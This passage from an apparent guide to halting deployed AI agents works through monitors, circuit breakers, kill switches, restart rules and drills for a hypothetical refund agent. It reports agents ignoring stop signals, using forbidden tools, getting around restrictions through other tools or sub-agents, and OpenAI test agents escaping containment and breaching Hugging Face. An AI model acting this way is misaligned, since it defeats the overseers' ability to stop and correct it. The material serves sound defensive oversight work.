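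On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor stopped about a third of the runs and lowered the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random stops would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which runs to stop. The error rule did fairly well, since 85% of the runs it stopped would have been wrong. The number rule did worse than chance because it counted list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. With three open models, the monitor was no better than random stops.

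Those results relied on a crude test of whether an answer was right. Gurram then rescored the GPT-4o-mini runs with software that compared each answer with what the tools should have returned. The monitor had stopped the run on 186 tasks. When the agent ran without the monitor, it got 100 of those tasks wrong, whereas 186 tasks picked at random would be expected to include 130 that it got wrong. Some of the gap is chance, because two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of tasks. But there was no evidence that the monitor could identify the runs that would fail, and Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that it reduced made-up answers on every model that used tools.

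The result applies to one simple monitor and an old model. The test software also caused many of the tool errors because it did not tell the agent which arguments each tool accepts. When Gurram supplied that information, malformed calls largely disappeared and the error rule stopped only 2.7% of runs. An operator should fix such avoidable errors before deciding whether to monitor for them.

The retailer can easily run the same comparison. Stopping a run at random catches a faulty refund 4% of the time, so 160 random stops a day would catch about six. The monitor catches 64 with the same number of stops, which is ten times better. If only 5% of the runs it flagged were faulty, it would be hardly better than chance, even if it had scored well on a benchmark.

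### Stop, retry or hand over

The response should depend on how reliable the alarm is, whether another attempt could succeed, and whether the agent has already paid. For the refund agent, the retailer could use these rules:

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| The run exceeded a limit | Stop it and give the request to staff |
| A fixed check failed before payment, and the tools are working | Return to the last lookup, name the failed check and retry once |
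| The retry failed too | Give the request to staff |
| A tool returned data in an impossible form | Stop without retrying and report the tool |
| Only a statistical monitor raised an alarm | Let the run finish, but hold the payment for review |
| The agent has already paid | Never rerun the payment; have staff review the case |

A failed check justifies an automatic retry because it is rarely wrong and shows the agent what to look at. One retry is a sensible limit, since Dubey's results don't show whether a second would help and the customer is waiting. A statistical alarm is wrong too often to justify anything stronger than a delay. If the agent could do something worse than overpay, such as delete a database, the retailer should accept more false alarms and stop the run at once.

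Holding the payment also lets the retailer find out whether the run would have failed, which it can't do if software ends the run. The agent finishes its work and only the payment waits, so the reviewer can see the decision it would have made. The retailer can then apply Gurram's test without extra grading by comparing the fault rate among held payments with the rate in its daily random sample.

Once the monitor is running, the retailer should draw its random sample of 200 from all the agent's proposed decisions, including those the monitor holds back, and keep the baseline at eight faults. If the monitor removes 64 of the 80 daily faults before payment, only about 0.9% of the refunds that go out without review are faulty. A sample of 200 of those refunds would contain about two faults on a normal day and four after the fault rate doubled. Both are far below the alarm line at 15, so the fleet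 alarm would miss the doubling.

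## Stopping a workflow or a whole fleet

A doubled fault rate usually has a cause that affects many runs, such as a new model or a broken data source. Stopping runs one at a time leaves that cause in place, so the operator has to restrict the whole workflow, or sometimes every agent it has deployed. Milder restrictions let customers keep getting answers while the team looks for the cause.

### Graded responses

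| Response | Mechanism | Speed | Side effects for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Queue: fewer requests released per hour | Seconds | Requests pile up, and faults continue at a lower rate |
| Require approval | Feature flag: proposed payments go to staff | Seconds | Up to 100 hours of staff time a day |
| Remove write access | Credential: read-only access replaces full access | Seconds to an hour | The agent prepares decisions but can't carry them out |
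| Disable one tool | Feature flag, or a block between agent and tool | From the next call | The agent may try another tool |
| Stop new runs | Queue: no requests released | Up to four minutes, the longest run | 83 more requests waiting every hour |
| Stop all runs | Process or network: software ends the runs or cuts their connections | Seconds | Unfinished work, and payments whose status nobody knows |

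If the retailer cut the refund agent to a quarter of its normal volume after the fault rate doubled, the extra loss would fall from $4,800 to $1,200 a day, but 1,500 requests a day would join the backlog. Requiring a person to approve each decision prevents more faults, but at three minutes each, 2,000 decisions would keep more than twelve people busy all day. Approval therefore works better for a small group, such as the 200 risky requests.

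*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a way to remove an agent's write access. It sorts tools into five tiers of rising risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. The agent needs a token for each tool, and every token expires after a set time or number of uses. Lowering the highest permitted tier to read-only would let the refund agent look up orders but not pay anyone. The change takes effect at once only if the payment system checks permissions on every call. If the system accepts an old credential that expires an hour later, and every refund in that hour is wrong, the delay costs an extra $4,800.

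Disabling a single tool is risky because the agent may use another tool to similar effect. If the retailer turns off refunds but not store credit, the agent may issue credit instead. An agent that delegates work may also get around a restriction through the agents it has started. *MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for controlling agents in service, recommends that any restriction an operator places on an agent also apply to those it has started. It reserves termination for critical violations that milder measures fail to contain.

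The difference between stopping new runs and stopping all runs depends on how long runs last. A typical refund takes 40 seconds, so on average only about one run is in progress at any moment. Freezing the queue stops the work almost as fast as ending every process, and it leaves no refund half-finished. A coding agent may work for hours, so its operator may have to end runs midway.

Cutting network connections is fast but can lock out the people who need to repair the system. In one incident reported on OpenAI's status page, some servers accidentally lost their connections, and the outage lasted longer because engineers had no emergency tool to restore them.

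### Who controls each switch

The mechanisms for stopping an agent may belong to different teams or companies. In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out the options for policymakers. They group the options by level of intervention, from the hardware that runs an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more owners with the technical control to carry out a stop, who may not be the system's developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. At the network level, for example, it could block one address or disconnect many.

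They suggest finding out, before ordering a stop, where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. For the refund agent, the least disruptive stop that works is usually at the payment system, because the retailer loses money only when a payment goes out. Wrong records from the order database affect all three of the retailer's agents that read it, and the database's owner has to act. If the model itself is at fault, the supplier could withdraw it, but the retailer can't count on reaching the supplier at night.

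### The three states of a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker automates one of these responses, usually by blocking calls to a failing tool. The names of its states come from electrical circuits, in which current flows when the circuit is closed:

- Closed: calls go through, and the software counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the software rejects every call immediately.
- Half-open: after a set wait, the software lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

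Without a circuit breaker, which is an automatic cutoff, agents keep retrying a failing service and add to its load. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a breaker for every external service an agent uses. Each breaker is healthy, degraded or open, and AWS advises storing its current state where every agent can read it. The example thresholds are an error rate of 50% within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, with a recovery attempt every 30 seconds.

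Those numbers suit busy systems. The refund agent makes only about 1.4 payments a minute, so a single failure could push the error rate in a 60-second window to 50% or more. If 1% of payments fail for ordinary reasons, such as a closed bank account, the breaker could open as many as 20 times a day. The retailer could instead require at least five failures in the last ten payments.

A breaker that counts errors also stays closed when the agent pays customers who are owed nothing, because the payment system accepts those payments. For the same reason, a successful trial payment doesn't show that the agent is making sound decisions again. The retailer should use the breaker for outages of the payment system or the order database, and require a person to lift any halt triggered by a high fault rate.

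### Why the stop must sit outside the agent

Telling an agent to stop is the easiest method, but agents don't reliably obey. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested this by giving agents standard signals when they logged in to a server. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew when a signal denied them access. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o withdrew only 55–75% of the time, and an open Llama model mostly did not engage with the signal. A request to slow down had no measurable effect on any of the models. Newer models may comply more often, but a halt is needed most when an agent isn't working as intended, which is also when its obedience is least reliable.

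Written permissions have the same weakness. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), the agent's instructions listed the permitted tools, but up to 37% of adversarial attempts to use forbidden tools succeeded. When software between the agent and its tools hid the forbidden ones, no attempts succeeded.

The software that runs the agent can also fail to hold back every action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested cases where an agent takes several actions in the same step and one needs approval. In every tested framework that had an approval gate before the action, the pause held up only the action that needed approval, and another could go ahead while the run waited. Suppose the refund agent asks to pay $400 and, in the same step, emails the customer that the money is on its way. The manager can refuse the payment, but the customer already has the email. The retailer should therefore enforce a hold in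 the payment and email systems themselves.

European rules on securities trading require a similar backup. According to *Resilience of trading systems*, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately and identify the algorithm behind each one. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the exchange must also be able to cancel a firm's orders itself, including when the firm cannot for technical reasons or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. A payment system that can reject an agent's payments without the agent's cooperation gives the retailer the same protection.

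### Knight Capital, August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had no such control. A technician failed to install new trading code on one of Knight's eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that activated it. On August 1, 2012, customers' orders turned the old function on. It split each order into smaller ones and kept sending them to the market, because a change in 2005 had disconnected the count that was supposed to stop it.

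In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The final loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool didn't show the limit, and Knight hadn't linked it to the system that sent orders. Elsewhere in the company, some trading strategies did shut down automatically when they reached their loss limits.

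Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. An operator should stop the payments or trades before attempting a repair or rollback.

The SEC had adopted a rule against such accidents in 2010. Its *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that brokers must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that seem erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and should be able to justify the limits they set. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

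For the refund agent, the equivalent is a cap on the total paid out per hour. If the busiest hour on record came to $11,000, the payment system could refuse any payment that would take the hour's total above $15,000 and then hold all further payments. Normal work would rarely reach the cap, and an agent that paid the same refund thousands of times could lose at most $15,000 before the hold.

### An automatic stop that failed

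A control can fail even when it is linked to the right system. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model took unauthorized actions on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was training and testing the model, not serving it to customers. According to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and a person stopped the run manually two and a half hours later.

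OpenAI had announced a halt rule for this situation the month before. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. With an alert at 15 minutes, the deadline would have been at about 45 minutes, roughly two hours before the actual stop.

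Detection took only a small part of the total time, so a faster monitor would have helped little. The halt needed someone to check that the run had ended, and a manual stop ready in case it hadn't. If every refund were wrong, a delay of two and a half hours would cost the retailer an extra $12,000, most of its allowance.

### When a missing signal should stop work

Monitoring can fail when an operator most needs it. Knight's monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate. An operator therefore has to decide in advance how long an agent may continue without each signal, based on how much harm it could do in that time.

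The refund agent could lose an extra $4,800 an hour if every refund were wrong, so the retailer might allow only 30 minutes without traces or payment totals. It can enforce this limit with an expiring permission to pay, similar to the tokens in *SafeHarness*. Separate monitoring software renews the permission every few minutes while the data is arriving. If the data stops or the monitor fails, the permission expires after 30 minutes and payments stop, even if nobody has noticed the failure. The drawback is that a monitoring outage also delays refunds.

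Late grades are less urgent because grading is meant to catch slower losses. If each day's grades arrive 24 hours late, the retailer still has two days' results after 72 hours, by which time a doubled fault rate would have cost $14,400. Payments should stop if grades are more than 24 hours late.

Stopping isn't always the safer choice. If an agent passes urgent messages to doctors and a signal is missing, the system should send the messages to staff, because holding them could harm patients.

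### China's market halts, January 2016

Automatic halts can also do harm. On January 1, 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker to calm its stock markets. If the CSI 300 share index rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the rest of the day.

On January 4, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33 p.m., about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the circuit-breaker rule that evening. China Daily's *China suspends stock market 'circuit breaker'* (2016) quotes the regulator as saying that the rule's negative effects outweighed its positive ones.

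*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a halt can hasten the selling it is meant to stop. Investors don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell, so as the index nears the level that triggers a halt, some sell early and push it down further. In data on US stock futures from 2013 to 2020, volatility rose as prices approached that level. Steep falls are volatile anyway, so this supports the explanation without proving it.

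The Chinese evidence covers only two days of halts. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the circuit breakers failed to stabilize the market and contributed to volatility. But the regulator's spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. Investors had also been worried about the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT.

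BOFIT adds that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer. Replaying a halt rule on past data, as the retailer did with its indicators, reveals this kind of problem before the rule takes effect. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to normal volatility and looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, because a large price change alone is weak evidence.

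If a retailer's customers learned that a surge in claims would suspend refunds, those with doubtful claims would also have a reason to file early, so the retailer shouldn't publish its thresholds. It should also use each pause to gather evidence, such as by grading a second sample before it lets payments continue. Trading in China, by contrast, resumed after 15 minutes whether or not anything had changed.

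### A complete halt rule for the refund agent

| Reading | What stops | What carries out the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more faults in the daily sample of 200 | All decisions, while staff grade 200 more | Payment and email systems |
| 11 or more faults in the second 200, or the CUSUM reaches 10 | All decisions, until a manager lifts the hold | Payment and email systems |
| Alarm on payments without an order lookup | All decisions, until a manager lifts the hold | Payment and email systems |
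| A payment would take the hour's total above $15,000 | All payments, until a manager lifts the hold | Payment system |
| No traces or payment totals for 30 minutes | All payments, until the data return | Expiring permission to pay |
| Daily grades more than 24 hours late | All payments, until the grades are in | Payment system |
| One confirmed disclosure of a customer's details | All runs and outgoing messages | On-call engineer, by revoking credentials |

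A hold on decisions covers refusals as well as payments, including payments already in the queue. The grading software sends its count directly to the payment and email systems, so the hold doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert. Grading the second sample takes roughly two hours, so this hold delays about 170 decisions.

The automatic hold also gives the retailer more time to detect a decline. The earlier plan gave the manager twelve hours to respond, so the alarm had to come by the second evening. Now a hold on the third evening is early enough, because the extra loss is still $14,400. The chance that the two samples catch a doubled fault rate in time rises from 84% to 93%.

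Five minutes after any hold begins, software checks whether the agent has made another payment. If it has, the on-call engineer revokes the agent's credentials. If payments continue, the engineer blocks the agent's connection to the payment system.

Runs already in progress may finish, but the payment system marks their decisions as awaiting review. It returns that status to the agent instead of an error message, which might prompt the agent to retry or look for another way to pay. *MI9* also recommends clear feedback so that restricted agents don't get caught in loops. The agent can tell customers that a person will review their request.

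The hold must also prevent double payments when work resumes. As Wang and colleagues showed, a restarted agent may word its request differently, so a duplicate check based on the request can fail. The payment system should create its own key from the order number and the item, and accept only one refund per key. Staff must approve a second partial refund for the same item. If a stop leaves a payment's status unknown, nobody should retry it until the payment system confirms that the money didn't go out.

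Staff then correct past errors, starting from the last day the agent worked acceptably. Two days at the doubled rate leave about 320 faulty refunds among 4,000. Reviewing all 4,000 would take 200 hours and recover at most $19,200, and probably much less, since some customers won't return the money. Staff should begin with payments they can still cancel and the request types in which graders found the most faults. They should also pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused. AWS recommends building such compensating transactions, which offset an earlier action, into recovery software.

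Meanwhile, staff take over the decisions. AWS suggests falling back first to an equivalent tool, then to a reduced service, and finally to people. It also suggests telling users when quality has dropped. Five people working eight hours each can decide about 800 requests a day, so the backlog grows by 1,200 a day and customers need to know about the delay. Staff should see the order record and the customer's request before the agent's proposed decision, which might otherwise sway them. They also need instructions and current contact lists stored outside the agent's systems. AWS warns that emergency procedures are often stored in the systems they are meant to work around, and that contact lists still name people who have left.

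After the manager lifts the hold, the payment system releases the approved refunds in small batches. In March 2026, OpenAI had a 30-minute disruption after an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions all at once.

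## Who decides on a halt and how work restarts

The refund agent's halt rule holds payments before anyone has looked at the alarm. An operator can instead have the system wait for someone to confirm the halt, or halt at a set time unless someone objects.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers the alarm | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | The agent stays stopped | Fast harm and cheap halts |
| Stop unless someone objects in time | The agent stops when the time runs out | Uncertain alarms, when someone can check them quickly |
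| Stop on confirmation | The agent keeps working | Slow harm and expensive halts |

A stop that needs confirmation is safe only if the slowest likely answer arrives within the time allowed. At the doubled fault rate, twelve hours without an answer costs the retailer $2,400, which it can afford if the alarm came early enough. If every refund were wrong, the $15,000 allowance would be gone in about three hours, so the cap on hourly payouts has to take effect without confirmation from a manager, who may be asleep.

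When both arrangements fit, the choice depends on what a mistaken halt costs. Stopping at once is cheaper if:

chance that the alarm is real × hourly loss from the decline > hourly cost of the halt

If the agent's performance declines three times a year, about 35% of alarms at the 15-fault line are real, because the line also gives five or six false alarms a year. Each hour without a halt after an alarm then costs an average of $70. A hold delays about 83 requests an hour, so it is worthwhile if each delayed request costs the retailer less than 84 cents. Once a second sample has confirmed the first, about 75% of alarms are real and that limit rises to $1.80.

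A stop that goes ahead unless someone objects suits a suspected disclosure of a customer's details, because someone has to read the message to confirm it. The retailer could give the on-call engineer 15 minutes to do this, after which software holds all outgoing messages unless the engineer has ruled out a disclosure. If the refund agent's performance has declined, a manager should check the figures for the retailer's two other agents before stopping them, because they may be working well.

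### Why pilots continue unstable approaches

Confirmation relies on people to stop work they would rather finish. Airlines rely on their crews to do the same. If a plane is too fast or off its path at a set height, the approach is unstable, and the crew must abandon the landing and climb away, which pilots call a go-around. Up to 4% of approaches are unstable, and *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews go around in only about 3% of those.

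To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. Just over half had recently flown both a go-around and an unstable approach that they continued, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one or the other. Those recalling a go-around rated the riskiness of the instability at 4.20 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those recalling a continued approach. The two groups were equally confident in flying a go-around. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots recalling a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those recalling a continued approach. Fewer than half of the pilots who had continued expected their company to reprimand them for it.

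Random assignment made the two groups of pilots comparable, but not their approaches. For example, more of the go-arounds involved wind shear (20% against 13%). The pilots also knew how each flight had ended.

Pilots also considered the criteria unrealistic, and they may be partly right. Go-arounds carry risks too. Crews report that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis proposed new criteria because the existing ones may require go-arounds when the risk is very low. Many of the 97% were therefore probably reasonable decisions, but a rule that crews nearly always ignore won't protect them on dangerous approaches.

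A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their compliance was close to 100%. Blajev and Curtis recommend setting compliance targets and following up, without punishment, on every unstable approach that continues to an unstable landing. They think automated alerts could be the most effective measure.

Such a rule works only if people trust its criteria, have a safe alternative and know that managers will notice if they ignore it. The retailer has to build that trust by showing staff the replay results on which the alarm line is based. It already has a safe alternative, because holding a payment is much less dangerous than a go-around. Managers can spot ignored alarms if the retailer uses its traces to count how many alarms should have led to a halt and how many did.

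### Alarms that people stop answering

Frequent false alarms may also slow people's responses. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition required no action. The researchers measured how quickly nurses outside the room responded to potentially critical alarms:

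| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Median response in intensive care |
|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes |

The last figure comes from only 27 alarms. On the general ward, the median response time showed no clear pattern, though the slowest responses became slower. The study didn't adjust for workload, and nurses with the sickest patients may have both more alarms and less time.

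Other results suggest that staff can still pick out the important alarms. In a later study at the same hospital, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical. Half of all alarms went unanswered for at least 10.4 minutes, but nurses answered the critical ones in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?*. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm, and every 128 extra alarms an hour added only one second. For less severe alarms, about five extra alarms an hour added a second.

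The Swedish staff were less sure who should respond. Most said the whole team was responsible, and one physician described alarms that kept beeping because everyone thought they were someone else's problem.

Hospitals need few false alarms, clear levels of severity and a named person to respond. The retailer can have all of these. The alarm threshold of 15 faults gives only five or six false alarms a year. The run-level monitor is more likely to cause alarm fatigue, because 96 of the 160 payments it holds each day are sound. The payments it holds should go into a review queue and never to the manager's phone. A manager can't check on an agent by looking at it, as a nurse can with a patient, so the alert should include the fault count, the estimated loss and what is already on hold.

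### Toyota's andon cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights a signal (an andon) and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position, and stops there unless someone has resolved the problem. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota does this to give the leader time to fix the problem and to keep the workstations in step if the line does stop.

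The interval is short because a team leader is nearby. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a plant with about one team leader for every eight workers, where a leader arrived within seconds. Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but visitors saw the line stop only once.

Workers must also feel free to pull the cord. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report of 2,000 pulls a week at a Toyota plant and about two at Ford. The comparison doesn't allow for differences between the factories, but any car factory almost certainly has more than two problems a week. According to IT Revolution, the team leader at Toyota thanks the worker who pulled the cord.

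The natural fixed position for halting the refund agent is just before the payment. The retailer can give every grader and customer service worker a button that alerts the on-call engineer, who has 30 minutes to resolve the problem before payments stop. If the fault rate has doubled, those 30 minutes cost $100. The button would let staff act on problems that no chart measures, such as an odd tone in the agent's replies.

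The retailer has no team leader a few steps away at 3 a.m. If nobody answers a mistaken call for eight hours, about 670 decisions will wait until morning. The retailer can accept that a few times a year but should pay for better night cover if it happens every week.

### Committees that monitor clinical trials

The people who answer an alarm may have reasons to keep the work going. A drug company, for example, wants its treatment to succeed, which is why many clinical trials have an independent data monitoring committee. Under guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, the committee regularly reviews the interim results, generally knowing which patients received which treatment, and advises the company to continue, change or end the trial (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management*, 2024). Members should have no significant financial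 connection to the company and no part in designing or running the trial (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring*, 2024). The company still makes the final decision. The FDA requires a committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent first.

Keeping interim results from the doctors who run a trial also protects the trial. Doctors who see early, unreliable figures may draw their own conclusions and stop enrolling patients. Green, Fleming and OʼFallon (1987) compared two research organizations and found more problems with enrollment and reporting in the one without committees. The organizations may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the committees made the difference.

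A committee needs members without a stake in the result, stopping boundaries agreed in advance, and data that arrive slowly enough for meetings. The refund agent can use up its allowance between two meetings, so a committee can't order its halts. The committee can set the $15,000 limit, review overridden halts, and decide whether a canary release has succeeded. The team that built the new version shouldn't see the comparison with the old one while it is running, because the team could declare success on a good day. A small retailer without outsiders to ask could use its finance department, which bears the losses and has no reason to defend the agent.

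### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI published the dates in its technical report on the incident:

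| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After agents had overloaded a shared software service, responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
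| July 7 | The tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | Another alert came, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it, so the failure was in the decision that followed. Staff judged that the strange behavior wasn't serious enough to justify a stop, and the test continued. Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who in early July still didn't know about the message board or its significance.

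OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier page might have changed little by itself, given the response to the June alert. The company's new 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default after a serious alert. OpenAI is also building software to end a test when nobody answers the page, and defining which behaviors require escalation, who may pause the work and who may approve restarting it. These measures still depend on a working shutdown, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.

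The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have, so the incident is weak evidence of how deployed agents behave. It is better evidence of how staff respond to an ambiguous alarm when no rule requires them to stop.

### Who may stop the refund agent and who may restart it

The retailer should let many people stop the agent but only a few restart it:

| Decision | Who may make it | If nobody acts |
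|---|---|---|
| Call for a stop | Any grader or customer service worker | Payments stop after 30 minutes |
| Hold decisions at an alarm line | Software | The hold continues |
| Lift a hold before the checks are complete | A manager and someone from finance, in writing | The hold continues |
| Stop the other two agents | A manager | They keep working |
| Return the agent to service | A manager outside the team that repaired it | The agent stays stopped |

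Each role needs a deputy, since an absent manager would otherwise extend every halt.

### The restart procedure

OpenAI's July repairs closed the route that its agents had used, but the agents found another within days. The retailer should therefore ask for evidence that the agent's work has recovered, as well as evidence that someone has fixed something. It could use six steps:

1. **Find the cause.** The explanation should fit the date of the decline and the kinds of refund that went wrong. The team should also be able to make the fault appear and disappear in a test environment.
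2. **Replay the stored failures.** The team runs the faulty version on them first. If that version now gets them right, the test can't show that the repair worked. The repaired version then attempts each one several times, because a single success may be luck.
3. **Check that the indicator is back at its baseline.** The repaired agent works on the same requests that staff are deciding by hand, but it can't pay anyone. A second person settles the cases in which the agent and the staff disagree. The agent passes if it gets no more than 22 of 400 requests wrong.
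4. **Get approval.** The manager reads the results and signs by name, once before the trial and again before full service.
5. **Run a limited trial.** The agent handles a quarter of the requests on the first day and half on the second, and staff grade 200 of its decisions each day.
6. **Write the record.** It gives the reading that caused the halt, the time of each decision and who made it, the cause, the versions now in service, the test results and the total loss. It also lists any alarm that someone chose to ignore.

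The third step is necessary because some indicators look normal during a halt even if the fault remains. For example, a halted agent makes no payments, so it can't make any without an order lookup. Staff decide about 800 requests a day, so they can collect 400 comparisons with the agent's decisions in half a day. A sound agent passes this check 95% of the time, while one that still has a fault rate of 8% passes about 3.5% of the time. An agent that has partly recovered, to a fault rate of 6%, passes nearly 40% of the time. The check also misses requests that both the agent and the staff get wrong, so the retailer still needs the trial.

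The size of the trial depends on how much of the allowance is left. If the hold came after two full days of the decline, the extra loss was already $9,600, which leaves $5,400. If the fault rate is still 8%, the two trial days would cost another $3,600, compared with $9,600 for two days at full volume. If the retailer also starts the CUSUM at 5, the retailer will catch an agent still at 8% by the second evening 93% of the time.

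### Restarting without a known cause

Sometimes the team won't find a cause. The investigation into Codex found several small faults but no explanation for a steady decline. The halt may also be a false alarm, as one in four would be with three real declines and one false halt a year. If the team always had to find a cause before restarting, a sound agent would stay stopped indefinitely while the backlog grew.

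If the decline began with a release, the retailer can restore the previous version while the search continues. It still has to run the third step, since the release may have coincided with some other change.

If there is no earlier version to restore, the manager can approve a restart on stronger evidence. The retailer could extend the comparison to a full day's 800 requests and allow at most 40 faults. A sound agent would pass 93% of the time, an agent with a 6% fault rate about 13% of the time, and one with an 8% fault rate less than once in 1,000 attempts. After the trial, the retailer could hold each payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it, and send staff the 200 risky requests each day. These limits should stay in place until the first figures for true losses arrive 14 days later. If the alarm goes off again before then, the agent should stay out of service until the team has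 found the cause.

A disclosure of a customer's details requires a stricter rule, because nobody can take the information back. The agent should return to work only when the team knows how the disclosure happened, or when the agent no longer has access to other customers' records.

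## Testing the halt and meeting legal duties

An expired credential or a new payment route could disable the refund agent's hold for months without anyone noticing. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during a real incident. An operator has to trigger the halt on purpose to find such a fault before an incident.

### Replays, planted faults and drills

The easiest test is to replay the six recorded declines through the current software, from the grades to the command that holds payments. The retailer can do this after every update. But the replay has to send its command to a copy of the payment system, so it can't show that the real system would hold payments.

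Staff can also plant faults in a copy of the agent that uses test accounts. Every row of the halt rule needs at least one planted fault, such as a wrong price in the order database, a missing trace feed or a message with a stranger's address in it. Staff should break the monitors too. If they shut down the software that renews the agent's permission to pay, payments should stop within 30 minutes. The person watching the dashboard shouldn't know what the fault is or when it will come, because people find faults more easily when they expect them.

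In a drill, a manager triggers the hold on live traffic at a quiet hour without warning the on-call engineer. Staff then check that no refund or store credit went out during the hold, that customers received the right message, and that each held payment goes out only once afterward. A 30-minute hold delays about 40 requests. If each delay costs the retailer 50 cents, the drill costs about $20 plus staff time. Some drills should assume that the hold has failed, so that the engineer has to revoke the agent's credentials or block its connection.

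The tests should time every link between the start of a decline and the last payment that completes. Suppose the retailer combines its replay and drill times and gets these invented results:

| Link | Planned | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Decline begins, to the end of the day whose sample raises the alarm | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| End of that day, to the count reaching the payment system | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
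| Count arrives, to the first refused payment | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| First refused payment, to the last completed one | 1 hour | 4 hours |

The grading software was sending its results only at the end of the night shift, and the bank was still processing payments it had received before the hold. At the doubled fault rate, 57 hours cost at most $11,400, within the $15,000 allowance. But if every refund were wrong, four hours of payments already at the bank could cost an extra $19,200. The retailer would need to send payments to the bank later or arrange a way to recall them.

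### How often to test

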